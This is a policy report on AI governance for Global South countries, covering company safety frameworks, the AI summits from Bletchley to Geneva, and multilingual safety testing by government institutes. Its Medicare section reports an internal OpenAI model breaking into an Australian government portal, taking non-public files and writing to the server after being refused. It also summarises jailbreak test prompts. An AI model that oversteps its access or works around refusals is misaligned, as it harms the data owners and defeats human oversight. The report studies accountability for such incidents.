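The scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. A careful company with a terse framework would score below a careless one with a detailed framework. For example, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a document describing a model's capabilities and test results), although it had promised in its framework to share such results. Rankings also depend on what the assessors include. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind here, but two other assessments that cover a wider range of safety work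 rank Google DeepMind higher.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The results on risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company is willing to accept, matter most for countries with no AI developer of their own. Ideally a company would state its tolerance as a probability and a severity, such as less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage. None of the 12 companies did. xAI came fairly close by naming a level of harm (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism), but it gave no probability.

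Stelling and colleagues also checked whether companies sought outside guidance or public input when they set their risk tolerance. Almost all scored 0%. Google DeepMind received 10% for referring to relevant research and to information shared in industry forums, neither of which is public input. No company documented a process for deciding how much risk was acceptable.

The dollar thresholds suggest that the public has something to add even on matters that seem technical. OpenAI's governance framework defines severe harm to include a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses. An attack that cost Malawi $900 million would fall below the financial threshold, yet it would damage Malawi's economy far more than a $1 billion loss would damage California's. A threshold in dollars gives less weight to harm in places where property is cheap and incomes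 are low. A few finance ministries in poorer countries would probably have raised this quickly if they had been consulted.

The Seoul commitments concern severe risks, so the companies did not promise in them to explain how they handle harms that fall below their own definitions of "severe". The companies might reply that these figures mark out only the most catastrophic risks and that they take smaller ones seriously elsewhere, which may be true.

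### Checks by outsiders

Foreign governments could rely more on the frameworks if independent experts checked them. G42 promises annual external audits of whether it complies with its framework. Anthropic promised outside reviews about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures, not of whether its safeguards worked. OpenAI provides for outside testing of its safeguards, but only where it considers this necessary and good enough testing is available. All 12 companies scored 0% for a commitment to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression.

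Checks made after an AI system causes harm may come too late. Stelling and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, which warns that some harms from AI could be irreversible or global and that advanced models might get around their restrictions. Airlines and nuclear operators learned much of what they know about safety from accidents. If AI developers cannot safely learn this way, outside experts need to examine the evidence before a company releases a model, and in some cases before it uses the model internally.

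The signatories at Seoul accepted that their approaches might change and promised to explain why in public updates. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of two companies' frameworks and found that both had weakened their commitments without clearly justifying the changes. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind removed the names of its internal review bodies and allowed itself to justify releasing a model by comparing the model's risk with that of competitors' models.

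Anthropic's February 2026 revision went further in substance, because it removed the promise to pause development unilaterally if safeguards were inadequate. But the company published long explanations of its reasons, so a government that had relied on the promise could at least read why it was removed.

The researchers conclude that current frameworks are more useful to companies for learning than to outsiders for holding companies to account. Flexible wording helps with learning, since nobody yet knows which safeguards will work, but governments and legislators increasingly use these documents for accountability as well.

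### Other disclosure channels

Since February 2025, the OECD has run a voluntary reporting framework for the code of conduct that the G7 adopted under its Hiroshima AI Process. Companies answer a common questionnaire about how they identify and manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers online, where anyone can read them, including governments outside the OECD and the G7. The common questions make companies easier to compare, but companies report on themselves and don't have to answer follow-up questions from readers.

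California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, goes further because it is law. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, which must also cover models they use only internally. A company that breaks its own framework faces fines of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. Words such as "may" and "as appropriate" therefore matter more, because they make it hard to show that a company has broken its framework.

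Anyone can read the published frameworks, but developers report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the law exempts those reports from public-records requests. From 2027 the office must produce an anonymised annual summary. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the fines. A foreign government therefore has no formal way to learn that a developer has breached its framework or to seek a penalty.

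OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the EU code, companies send a fuller framework to the European Commission and may publish a summary. OpenAI says that, where appropriate, its risk assessments draw on feedback from the US government, the European Commission and other government agencies. OpenAI seems to include the Commission, a foreign regulator, because it regulates a market that OpenAI does not want to leave. Other governments could in principle be included for the same reason, but this works best for large markets and perhaps for groups of countries that legislate together.

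### When Australia learned of the Medicare breach

These channels all deal mainly with companies' plans. An incident in Australia in 2026 shows when a foreign government may learn what a model has done.

On 18 June, or the early hours of 19 June in Canberra, an internal OpenAI model without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching public spending on medicine. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it gained access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public files and wrote a small test file to the server. Investigators have found no evidence that it reached patients' records.

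Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on nearly 100 pages of government emails and messages, reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. The team had found it during a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI first told the Australian government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the breach and at least four weeks after documenting it, in an email to a mailbox where the public can report security flaws.

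Australia had contacts at OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026) reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, travelled to California in early September to meet OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other technology leaders. OpenAI already knew about the breach by then, but according to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, his government received no notification until the email.

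Australia was responsible for some of the later delay. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, did not see the email for almost 36 hours. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the breach until 19 September, nine days after the email arrived. The public did not learn of it until 24 September, when Albanese described it in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) in New York.

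The emails also show that a government's interest in disclosure can differ from its citizens'. On 18 September the agency's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach "without mutual agreement". There may have been good reasons to finish securing the system first, but for several days the Australian public depended on both the company and the government to reveal what had happened.

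At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. This is the most worrying detail for other governments, because even a wealthy state with a capable cyber agency was relying on the developer to find the incident and choose to report it.

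### What Australia's complaint achieved

Once Australia knew, Albanese complained to Altman directly. His government set up a taskforce, sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence, and began to consider mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome. Altman declined to attend the hearing, but according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), Kwon said there that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly.

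There is some evidence that this changed the company's behaviour. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that, in the week before the hearing, OpenAI had told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. Kwon credited a new system that monitors models during tests and raises an alarm if they use the internet in ways they should not. Australia did fairly well by the standard of contestability, because it complained to people who had to answer politically and they changed a practice.

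None of this happened through a procedure in a safety framework. Australia could rely on its signals intelligence agency, an AI Safety Institute, a parliament that could attract a senior executive from San Francisco, and a market AI companies hope to invest in. Most Global South countries have less of each. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. An agency with no security team might leave such an email unread for months, and its government might have no one at the company to call.

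On 16 September, while Australian officials were still investigating, OpenAI published a voluntary policy on disclosing such behaviour, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. It covers cases in which a model departs from its intended goals or instructions. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. More complex cases, including those that may require the company to notify an outside party, have no fixed timetable, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. This last group is likely to include incidents that affect foreign governments, which are the cases other countries most need to hear about.

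The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that OpenAI is also working on ways to report safety and security incidents to the US government. This follows the pattern set at Seoul, where the home government is the natural recipient of details that others do not get. If Washington had known about the Medicare breach in August, it would probably have told Canberra, a close ally. A government with weaker ties to Washington could not count on being told.

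SB 53 would probably not have helped Australia much either. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which OpenAI defines as dozens of deaths or $1 billion in losses. A model that broke into a government server and read some non-public statistics did nowhere near that much harm. The reason to report it was that the model had ignored repeated refusals and gone around them, and a threshold based only on damage misses such warnings.

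The health ministry with the faulty chatbot would be in a worse position than Australia. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach before the Australian government did, and the problem was getting the company to share what it knew. The chatbot's developer may not know that anything is wrong. The ministry could report the fault under the company's promise to encourage third parties to find problems, but the Seoul text does not oblige the company to reply. Companies made a separate commitment on testing in more languages only at the New Delhi summit in February 2026.

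## The AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have held four AI summits, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Companies made their safety promises in Seoul, and governments agreed texts of their own at all four summits. The series has no charter or permanent membership, so each host decides whom to invite, what to discuss and who may enter the building. India was the first host from the Global South, so the New Delhi summit is the best evidence so far of what a Southern government can change as host.

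The focus of the summits was already shifting before India hosted one. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, describes a shift from the existential risks of frontier AI at Bletchley to the real-world impact of AI in New Delhi. The official names changed accordingly, from Britain's AI Safety Summit to France's AI Action Summit and India's AI Impact Summit.

### Who attended and who signed

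Most of the signature counts in the table below come from *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda*, an analysis by Research ICT Africa, a think tank in Cape Town. The notes on civil society draw on *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (2026), by Hickok, Mohan and colleagues at the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of companies, investors, academics and civil society groups, and at the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi. Both organisations held events around the New Delhi summit and campaign for a larger role for civil society, so they have a stake in the question.

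| Summit | Countries taking part | Who signed | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28, on a list drawn up by Britain | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Limited participation |
| Seoul, May 2024 | A similar number, in a smaller event | Leaders' text: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers' text: 27 countries and the EU, without China | Limited role |
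| Paris, February 2025 (India as co-chair) | Over 100 | 61 signatories, including China and India, without the United States and Britain | Places on a steering committee and in working groups, but restricted access to the main summit |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Over 100 | 91 countries and organisations by 24 February, including the United States, Britain and China | Sessions inside and outside the official programme, but no access on 19 February |

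At Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted a declaration on the first day and agreed that their safety institutes would cooperate on research. Singapore was the only member of the Group of 77 among them. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed only the ministers' statement the next day. The number of Southern signatories at Seoul therefore depends on which text is counted. The leaders' declaration had fewer signatories overall, but it led to joint technical work.

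The number of signatories roughly doubled in Paris, but Britain and the United States, where most frontier AI companies are based, refused to sign.

Both countries signed in New Delhi. By 21 February 2026, the last day of the event, 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed the declaration. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). An Indian government magazine, New India Samachar (2026), still gave 91 in its issue for the second half of March. Sengupta's figure of 92 implies either a later endorsement or a different way of counting. The 91 were 89 countries and two organisations (the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency).

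The list of endorsers in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lacks only Costa Rica and Guatemala. Adding those two and sorting the countries by UN regional group gives this result:

| UN regional group | Member states | Endorsed the declaration | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 12 | 22% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 24 | 44% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 12 | 36% |
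| Eastern Europe | 23 | 16 | 70% |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 25 | 86% |

More African states endorsed the New Delhi declaration than the six that the UN advisory body counted as party to any of seven earlier texts. But more than three-quarters of African governments did not endorse it, even though its main themes were development and access. South Africa, Nigeria, Argentina and Pakistan are all missing from the list, although Nigeria signed at Bletchley. A government may be missing because it objected, because its ministry was slow or because it sent nobody, and the list does not show which. Holding the summit in the South brought in many more Southern countries, but Western countries were still far more likely to sign.

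### How India made the agenda

India set up seven working groups, on economic growth and social good, access to AI resources, social empowerment, safe and trusted AI, human capital, science, and resilience and efficiency. It also formed expert engagement groups and gave accreditation to pre-events that other organisations held, some of them abroad. The working groups' results are on the website of IndiaAI, the government's AI programme.

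The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, hosted one of the pre-events in Geneva on 17 November 2025 with two Indian organisations and the support of India's mission to the UN. Its *SC Pre-Summit Event* (2025) announced a one-hour lunchtime meeting at the Palais des Nations, the UN's Geneva headquarters, about how countries could cooperate so that AI supports inclusive development. A diplomat from a small country working in Geneva could attend without missing a day's work or flying to Delhi.

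The effect of such meetings is harder to establish. The declaration has a section for each of the seven working groups, so whoever chose the groups' subjects clearly influenced the text. Hickok and colleagues find no comparable way for ideas raised in pre-events and panels to reach the text. They report that organisers had no standard process for collecting and combining outside contributions, and describe the avenues for influence as often opaque.

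Participation in New Delhi was therefore meaningful for India's government, because the summit's themes, vocabulary and products are recognisably its own. The evidence that it was meaningful for other Southern governments is weaker. They may have changed the declaration during negotiation, but the text doesn't record who proposed what. An African or Latin American organisation that spoke at a pre-event would find it even harder to tell whether its contribution made any difference.

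### The day of the Prime Minister's speech

For most of the week the summit was unusually open. Members of the public could attend, more than 300 exhibitors from 30 countries showed their products, and India extended the event by a day because so many people came. Civil society groups ran sessions in the main programme and at satellite events. More than 400 people from universities, civil society, companies and governments attended the Hickok team's side event.

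On 19 February the organisers closed the venue to the public, and Hickok and colleagues report that civil society could not attend that day. Narendra Modi, India's Prime Minister, spoke, and presidents, prime ministers and ministers set out their priorities in a plenary session. In the evening, company executives met government leaders at a roundtable on investment, research and AI deployment. Leaders held no equivalent roundtable with trade unions or human rights organisations. The summit's guests included the heads of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

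Executives of companies that governments may one day regulate had time with those governments' leaders, while the organisations most likely to ask for regulation had none. Closing a building while more than 20 heads of state are visiting is ordinary security practice, and the closure also kept out other people who had registered for that day. But security doesn't explain why executives were treated differently from everyone else.

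Admitting civil society to the hall that day would probably not have changed the declaration, since officials usually settle such texts before their leaders arrive. Hickok and colleagues say the main problem is the separation between the governments' discussions and everyone else's, which they say has persisted through all four summits. In New Delhi, they write, the limits of inclusion "weren't negotiated; they were granted." Inclusion of this kind belongs on the tokenistic rungs of Arnstein's ladder, because the host could widen access one day and withdraw it the next.

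### What the signatories agreed to

The New Delhi declaration is short and carefully worded. The signatories "take note" of something six times and "recognize" something six times. The UN General Assembly agreed in 2001 that taking note expresses neither approval nor disapproval. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, including three times in the phrase "voluntary and non-binding". The signatories describe themselves as "committed" only once, in the last sentence, where they are committed to advancing their "shared aspirations".

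Much of the New Delhi declaration introduces initiatives that India and its partners had prepared. The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI is a framework for wider access to AI resources. The Global AI Impact Commons is a platform for sharing successful uses of AI so that other countries can copy them. Other sections cover a network of scientific institutions, a platform for social uses of AI, and guidance on retraining workers and saving energy. A government with few specialists might find some of these useful, but no signatory promised to fund any of them.

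The declaration does not commit its signatories to adopting frameworks for sovereign AI or for digital public infrastructure that works across borders, although Research ICT Africa writes that 88 countries committed to formally adopting both. The signatories do not commit to the Charter either and only take note of it.

The summit's agreement on safety is in a two-paragraph section called "Secure and Trusted AI". In the first, the signatories recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and policy frameworks that allow innovation while promoting the public interest. In the second, they recognise the development of a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices that anyone can adapt to local conditions.

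The section contains no duty to test a model before release, no limit on acceptable risk and no procedure for telling a country about an incident. It does not mention frontier AI or the companies' safety frameworks, and the words "safety", "risk", "harm" and "human rights" do not appear anywhere in the declaration. At Bletchley, by contrast, governments had warned of potentially catastrophic harm from the most capable models.

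India's working group on the subject was called "safe and trusted AI", so at some point "secure" replaced "safe". The declaration doesn't show who wanted the change. One plausible explanation is that India needed the United States to sign. The United States had refused to sign in Paris and had since removed "safety" from the name of its AI institute. Shortly before the summit, it had also withheld its support from the second *International AI Safety Report*, which the declaration does not mention.

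The declaration's wide support probably helps explain its thin content. Israel and Iran both endorsed it, as did Russia and Ukraine, and the United States and China. A text acceptable to all of them was unlikely to restrict any of them much. India could have sought a stronger text from fewer countries, but the United States might again have declined to endorse it.

The Trusted AI Commons might still help the health ministry with the faulty chatbot. If the Commons comes to include medical questions in the ministry's language, the staff could test the chatbot themselves and document its errors, but the declaration would not give them anyone to send the results to.

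### The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments

On 19 February, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, a separate set of promises made by companies at the summit. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture India's AI Trajectory from Consensus to Capability*, a consultancy's account of the summit, names seven foreign companies that joined (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four Indian developers (BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket). No Indian company was among the original Seoul signatories. The account names no Chinese company.

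In the first commitment, companies agreed to analyse how people use their AI systems and publish anonymised, aggregated results, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The results are meant to give governments evidence on jobs, skills and productivity. India's IT ministry, quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, expects this to help governments and institutions plan for the benefits and risks of AI.

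This could be valuable to a labour ministry that has no other way to learn which occupations in its country use AI and for which tasks. But the ministry could not easily check the figures, because only the company has the underlying records. Aggregation protects users' privacy but may hide small countries and minority languages, which have fewer users. A government also could not learn from usage data which tests a model had failed or what incidents it had caused.

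The second commitment is to "multilingual and contextual evaluations". IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026) reports that companies will work with governments and local organisations on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for testing AI in under-represented languages and cultural settings. Companies can still choose their own tools and methods.

Accounts differ on whether this promise covers safety. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), another consultancy's account, describes it as extending safety testing to models' multilingual abilities. The announcement reported by IANS refers to AI systems' effectiveness and performance. The difference is important for the health ministry because a model can write a language fluently and still give dangerous medical advice in it. Under the narrower reading,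 a company could keep its promise by measuring only fluency.

Even in December 2026, it is difficult to tell which publications resulted from the commitments. Anthropic began publishing data on how people use its Claude models in February 2025, and OpenAI released a large study of ChatGPT use in September 2025. A further report from either company might be a response to New Delhi or the next in a series it had already planned. The commitments, as IANS reports them, have no deadline, no common format and no body to collect the results, so an outsider has to search each company's publications and guess which ones count.

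Stronger evidence would be information that companies did not publish before, such as usage figures broken down by language for low-income countries, or the errors a model makes in a language that few developers had tested. A ministry could also ask signatories which of their publications they regard as fulfilling the promise. The companies have no obligation to answer, but asking takes little effort, and the replies would be easy to compare.

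### What a Southern host changed and left out

Hickok and colleagues credit India with bringing the needs of the Global Majority into the official programme. They welcome the New Delhi declaration's attention to access, sovereignty and locally relevant innovation. The Paris summit had already addressed digital divides, but India made access the declaration's first theme. The company commitments gave similar prominence to language.

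These themes are part of serious governance. Governments put capacity-building first in the consultations before the UN's Global Dialogue, and many of them would gain little from a summit devoted only to catastrophic risk.

The critics' strongest evidence is the declaration's wording. DGA Group notes that AI safety was not a core theme of the summit, and Hickok and colleagues criticise the absence of human rights and of any way to track voluntary promises. Research ICT Africa calls the governance commitments minimal and points out that the declaration does not say how countries would close the gaps in infrastructure, computing power and funding that keep them from "democratised" AI.

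Research ICT Africa also compares New Delhi's results with those of earlier summits. After Bletchley and Seoul, more governments set up safety institutes, and in Paris 11 governments, including Chile, India, Kenya and Morocco, joined a coalition on the environmental effects of AI. Research ICT Africa finds that no new coalition of middle powers came out of New Delhi. This seems a fairer criticism than the lack of binding rules, since no summit in the series has produced any. Southern governments could have formed such a coalition without Washington's or Beijing's consent.

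The summit was more successful at attracting money, with reported investment pledges ranging from about $200 billion to $250 billion. Some of that may pay for infrastructure that developing countries need. But Hickok and colleagues warn that the White House and American AI companies now also use the language of sovereignty to sell their products, and that countries without real autonomy may end up renting models from those companies. For them, the lasting image of the summit was Modi holding hands with technology executives, all men and mostly American.

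Critics who preferred the Bletchley agenda will find the risks of the most capable models missing from the New Delhi declaration. Research ICT Africa argues that the global safety debate has paid too much attention to those risks and too little to targeted hate, discrimination and damage to elections. The summit made access to AI part of the agenda but left both kinds of harm out of the declaration, so one cannot say that India, as a Southern host, redefined safety around the harms that Southern researchers report.

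The summit could have served both governments worried about frontier AI and those worried about sovereignty with a clause asking developers to warn any country whose public systems their models had entered. The declaration contained nothing about notification. Four months after the summit, an OpenAI model got into the Medicare portal of Australia, which had endorsed the declaration. Washington or the companies might have rejected such a clause, but it would have been a modest request in which rich and poor countries shared an interest.

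### Preparing for Geneva

Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss government worked closely with India on the preparations even before the New Delhi summit, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *AI Summit 2027* (2026). President Guy Parmelin announced the plan there. Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit.

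The theme of the 2027 Geneva summit is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities: using AI for prosperity and progress for all, and fostering its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The second priority brings the word "safe" back into the summit's language. Fabiola Gianotti, who directed the CERN physics laboratory until 2025, will help shape the summit's content as the Swiss government's delegate.

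On 1 April 2026, two Swiss organisations, the ICT4Peace foundation and GenAI Zürich, held an early, invitation-only consultation roundtable for the 2027 Geneva summit, with Swiss officials among the moderators. The organisers also received 55 written submissions, 52 of them with substantive answers, according to Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available*. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) summarises both sets of contributions without naming the contributors. Anonymity may have helped people speak frankly, but it also prevents readers from checking whether a proposal came from a Swiss company or a Ghanaian union.

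The Swiss communications office then co-hosted an online workshop on 6 May with the organisations behind *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps*. More than 65 people took part, in groups for Africa, Latin America, Asia, Europe and North America. Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) reports that human rights came up first in every region. The African group wanted protection against African data being extracted without communities' consent, and asked how lower-income countries could get access to data and computing power in practice. The Latin American group wanted companies to be expected to check their effects on human rights. The Asian group asked whether anyone would track and follow up on the New Delhi promises.

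Participants most consistently asked for travel funding and help with visas. They also wanted a formal role for civil society in setting the agenda, an explanation of how the organisers use contributions, and a public register of commitments. The office told the workshop that hearing from people and companies in the Global South was a particular priority. In July the Swiss minister responsible, Albert Rösti, said Switzerland wanted to emphasise the participation of developing countries at the summit, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

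The official August announcement describes a series of "Road to Geneva" events, with consultations open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. It contains no promise of travel funds, visa support or a formal role in setting the agenda, although the organisers still have time to offer them.

The 2027 Geneva summit will cost about 6 million Swiss francs, and money may be tight. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* reports that sponsors may contribute but may not exert undue influence. However, digitalswitzerland, an industry association that promotes the country's digital economy, already has a privileged position. Its *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027* states that, as an official partner, the association can "contribute directly" to shaping the event. At the May workshop, civil society groups had asked for much the same standing.

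Geneva has practical advantages for poorer governments, because most already have diplomats there. The Swiss have also scheduled the summit back to back with AI for Good, an annual UN conference, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026), so one trip can cover both. These advantages help a small organisation in Dhaka or Lusaka less, because it has no office in Geneva and its staff may not get visas. Hickok and colleagues warn that participation from the Global Majority might fall in Geneva without a dedicated effort.

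The Swiss government hopes for a joint declaration, which the Emirates would develop further in 2028. Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026) reports that Rösti nevertheless wants companies to set most of the standards for trustworthy AI. Another voluntary text therefore seems likely. Daniel Stauffacher, the founder of ICT4Peace, has been urging Switzerland to aim higher. The foundation's page *Geneva 2027 AI Summit* lists his articles and speeches since September calling for the summit to deal with extreme AI risks, including a *Le Temps* article arguing that ambition cannot be had on the cheap.

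India's government is still pursuing the access agenda after the New Delhi summit. On 1 December 2026, its scientific adviser and a Swiss partner held a "Road to Geneva" roundtable in Bengaluru on public AI infrastructure. Business News This Week's *India and Switzerland Explore Partnership to Build* reports that they discussed access to computing power, secure data sharing and energy-efficient data centres. The participants it lists were officials, researchers, academics and technology experts.

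## The safety institutes and testing in more languages

A group of government institutes tested AI models in ten languages a year before companies promised in New Delhi to test theirs in more languages. The institutes belong to an international network that grew out of a statement of intent on AI safety science issued at the Seoul summit, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The network started work that November. Its members compare methods for testing advanced models, run joint tests and write guidance, but the network cannot order a developer to change anything.

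### Ten members, one of them African

The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The same ten founded the network, and all except Kenya had adopted the leaders' declaration at Seoul.

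Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, said in February 2026 that Kenya was the only member of the network of safety institutes from the Global South, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). This leaves out Singapore, a rich member of the Group of 77 that has led much of the network's testing. More precisely, Kenya is the only African member and the only one without a high-income economy. No country in Latin America or South Asia belongs to the network, and neither does China.

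The network dropped "safety" from its name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, as MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) reported. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain coordinates it. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The American and British governments had already dropped the word from their own institutes' names, so the network may simply have followed its two most powerful members.

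Since the change, the network has produced guidance rather than tests. In 2026 it completed its first document on best practice, which covers how to define an evaluation's purpose, choose benchmarks, make results comparable and keep useful records. It is intended for evaluators outside government, so a university in Accra can use it as freely as one in London. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no joint test published by the network after the three it ran in 2024 and 2025.

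### India's unfinished institute

India is the most conspicuous absence. In January 2025 its IT ministry announced a hub-and-spoke AI Safety Institute that would link the ministry with companies and research institutions around the country. The ministry advertised for a director in May 2026, according to *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, an October opinion article in Hindustan Times.

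Accounts differ on whether India's safety institute exists. Shinde (2026), in *As AI agents grow more autonomous, India faces a safety-regulation test*, wrote on 23 September that the government had established it. Two weeks later Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of the government's IndiaAI Mission, spoke of its formal constitution as still to come, but said that 13 projects were already in place under the mission's "Safe and Trusted AI" programme (Ayush, 2026, *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks*). India therefore seems to have had a research programme by October but not yet a formally constituted institute. Okolo called it the first safety institute in a Global Majority country, but she was describing an announcement more than a working body.

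India may be absent from the network simply because it has no safety institute. The lack of one also limits what India can find out for itself. According to Hindustan Times, no Indian organisation is dedicated solely to testing the models that companies release to Indian users. At the event where Shrivastava spoke, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, said that India had not produced a single AI safety benchmark.

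India has instead sought access through diplomacy. In July 2026 a senior official, S. Krishnan, said that India was talking to the US government about joining Project Glasswing, a programme in which Anthropic and other companies use an advanced model to find weaknesses in critical software. IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) quotes him as saying that India wanted to "stress-test" its own systems. He added that India could do 60–70% of the work with models it already had. Joining would help India defend its networks but would not let it assess whether the model was safe to release. The talks also suggest how much control the developer's home government has over access to such models.

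### What members can see

A test before release can show a government what a model does while the developer can still change or withhold it. Britain's institute has partnerships with Google DeepMind and other developers. In August 2024, the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that covered access to major new models before release. Adan and colleagues examined 12 projects that evaluated AI for African languages or settings between 2022 and 2025 and found no documented pre-release access in any of them, so the projects' findings came too late to affect the decision to release.

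Membership of the network does not by itself give members access to models before release. The British and American institutes arranged their own access with companies, and the network's first two joint tests used models that anyone could already download. Kenya's seat is therefore weaker evidence of visibility than it may appear. It lets Kenyan staff discuss methods and examine the results of joint tests closely, but does not necessarily let them see the next OpenAI or Google model before release.

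Members still know substantially more than outsiders, even about models already on the market. In the 2025 multilingual test, institutes read the models' full answers and knew which model had given each one. The published report identifies the models only as "Model A" and "Model B". In Kiswahili, their safety scores differed by as much as 31 percentage points in some categories. A health ministry choosing between the two for a Kiswahili chatbot could not tell from the report which was which.

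A ministry could repeat the test because the institutes put the questions and scoring measures online in Moonshot, an open-source testing toolkit. This improves transparency, but only for ministries with staff who can run the models and grade the answers. Tests involving weapons or hacking are likely to stay less open. Canada's institute has argued that evaluators should explain their aims and methods but withhold sensitive datasets, because publishing them could help people misuse a model.

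### How the institutes tested ten languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the multilingual test that the institutes ran in the months up to February 2025. Singapore led the test, with Japan as co-lead. It covered Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, which is spoken mainly in southern India.

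The institutes took 699 English prompts from three existing datasets. Of these, 251 tested whether a model resisted jailbreaking, meaning attempts to get around its safeguards. Another 148 concerned privacy, and 100 each concerned violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property violations. Some prompts were harmless, to imitate ordinary use. Staff translated the prompts by hand or corrected machine translations, which produced over 6,000 new prompts in nine languages.

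Singapore then ran the prompts on two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model automatically judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant, and whether it was a refusal. Each institute had people grade the answers in one to three languages. Where the human graders disagreed with the automated judge, the published scores use the human grades.

### What they found

Across the languages, people judged an average of 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's acceptable. The models did slightly worse in most other languages than in English, but all results were within about 10 to 15% of the English ones. Safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave an acceptable answer to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts.

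Japanese is a well-resourced language with an enormous amount of text online, so the results do not divide neatly between rich and poor countries. The gap between French and English averaged only about 1%. On privacy, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other. The test supports the claim that safety in English does not guarantee safety in other languages, but it gives less support to the idea that a language's resources predict how safe a model will be in it.

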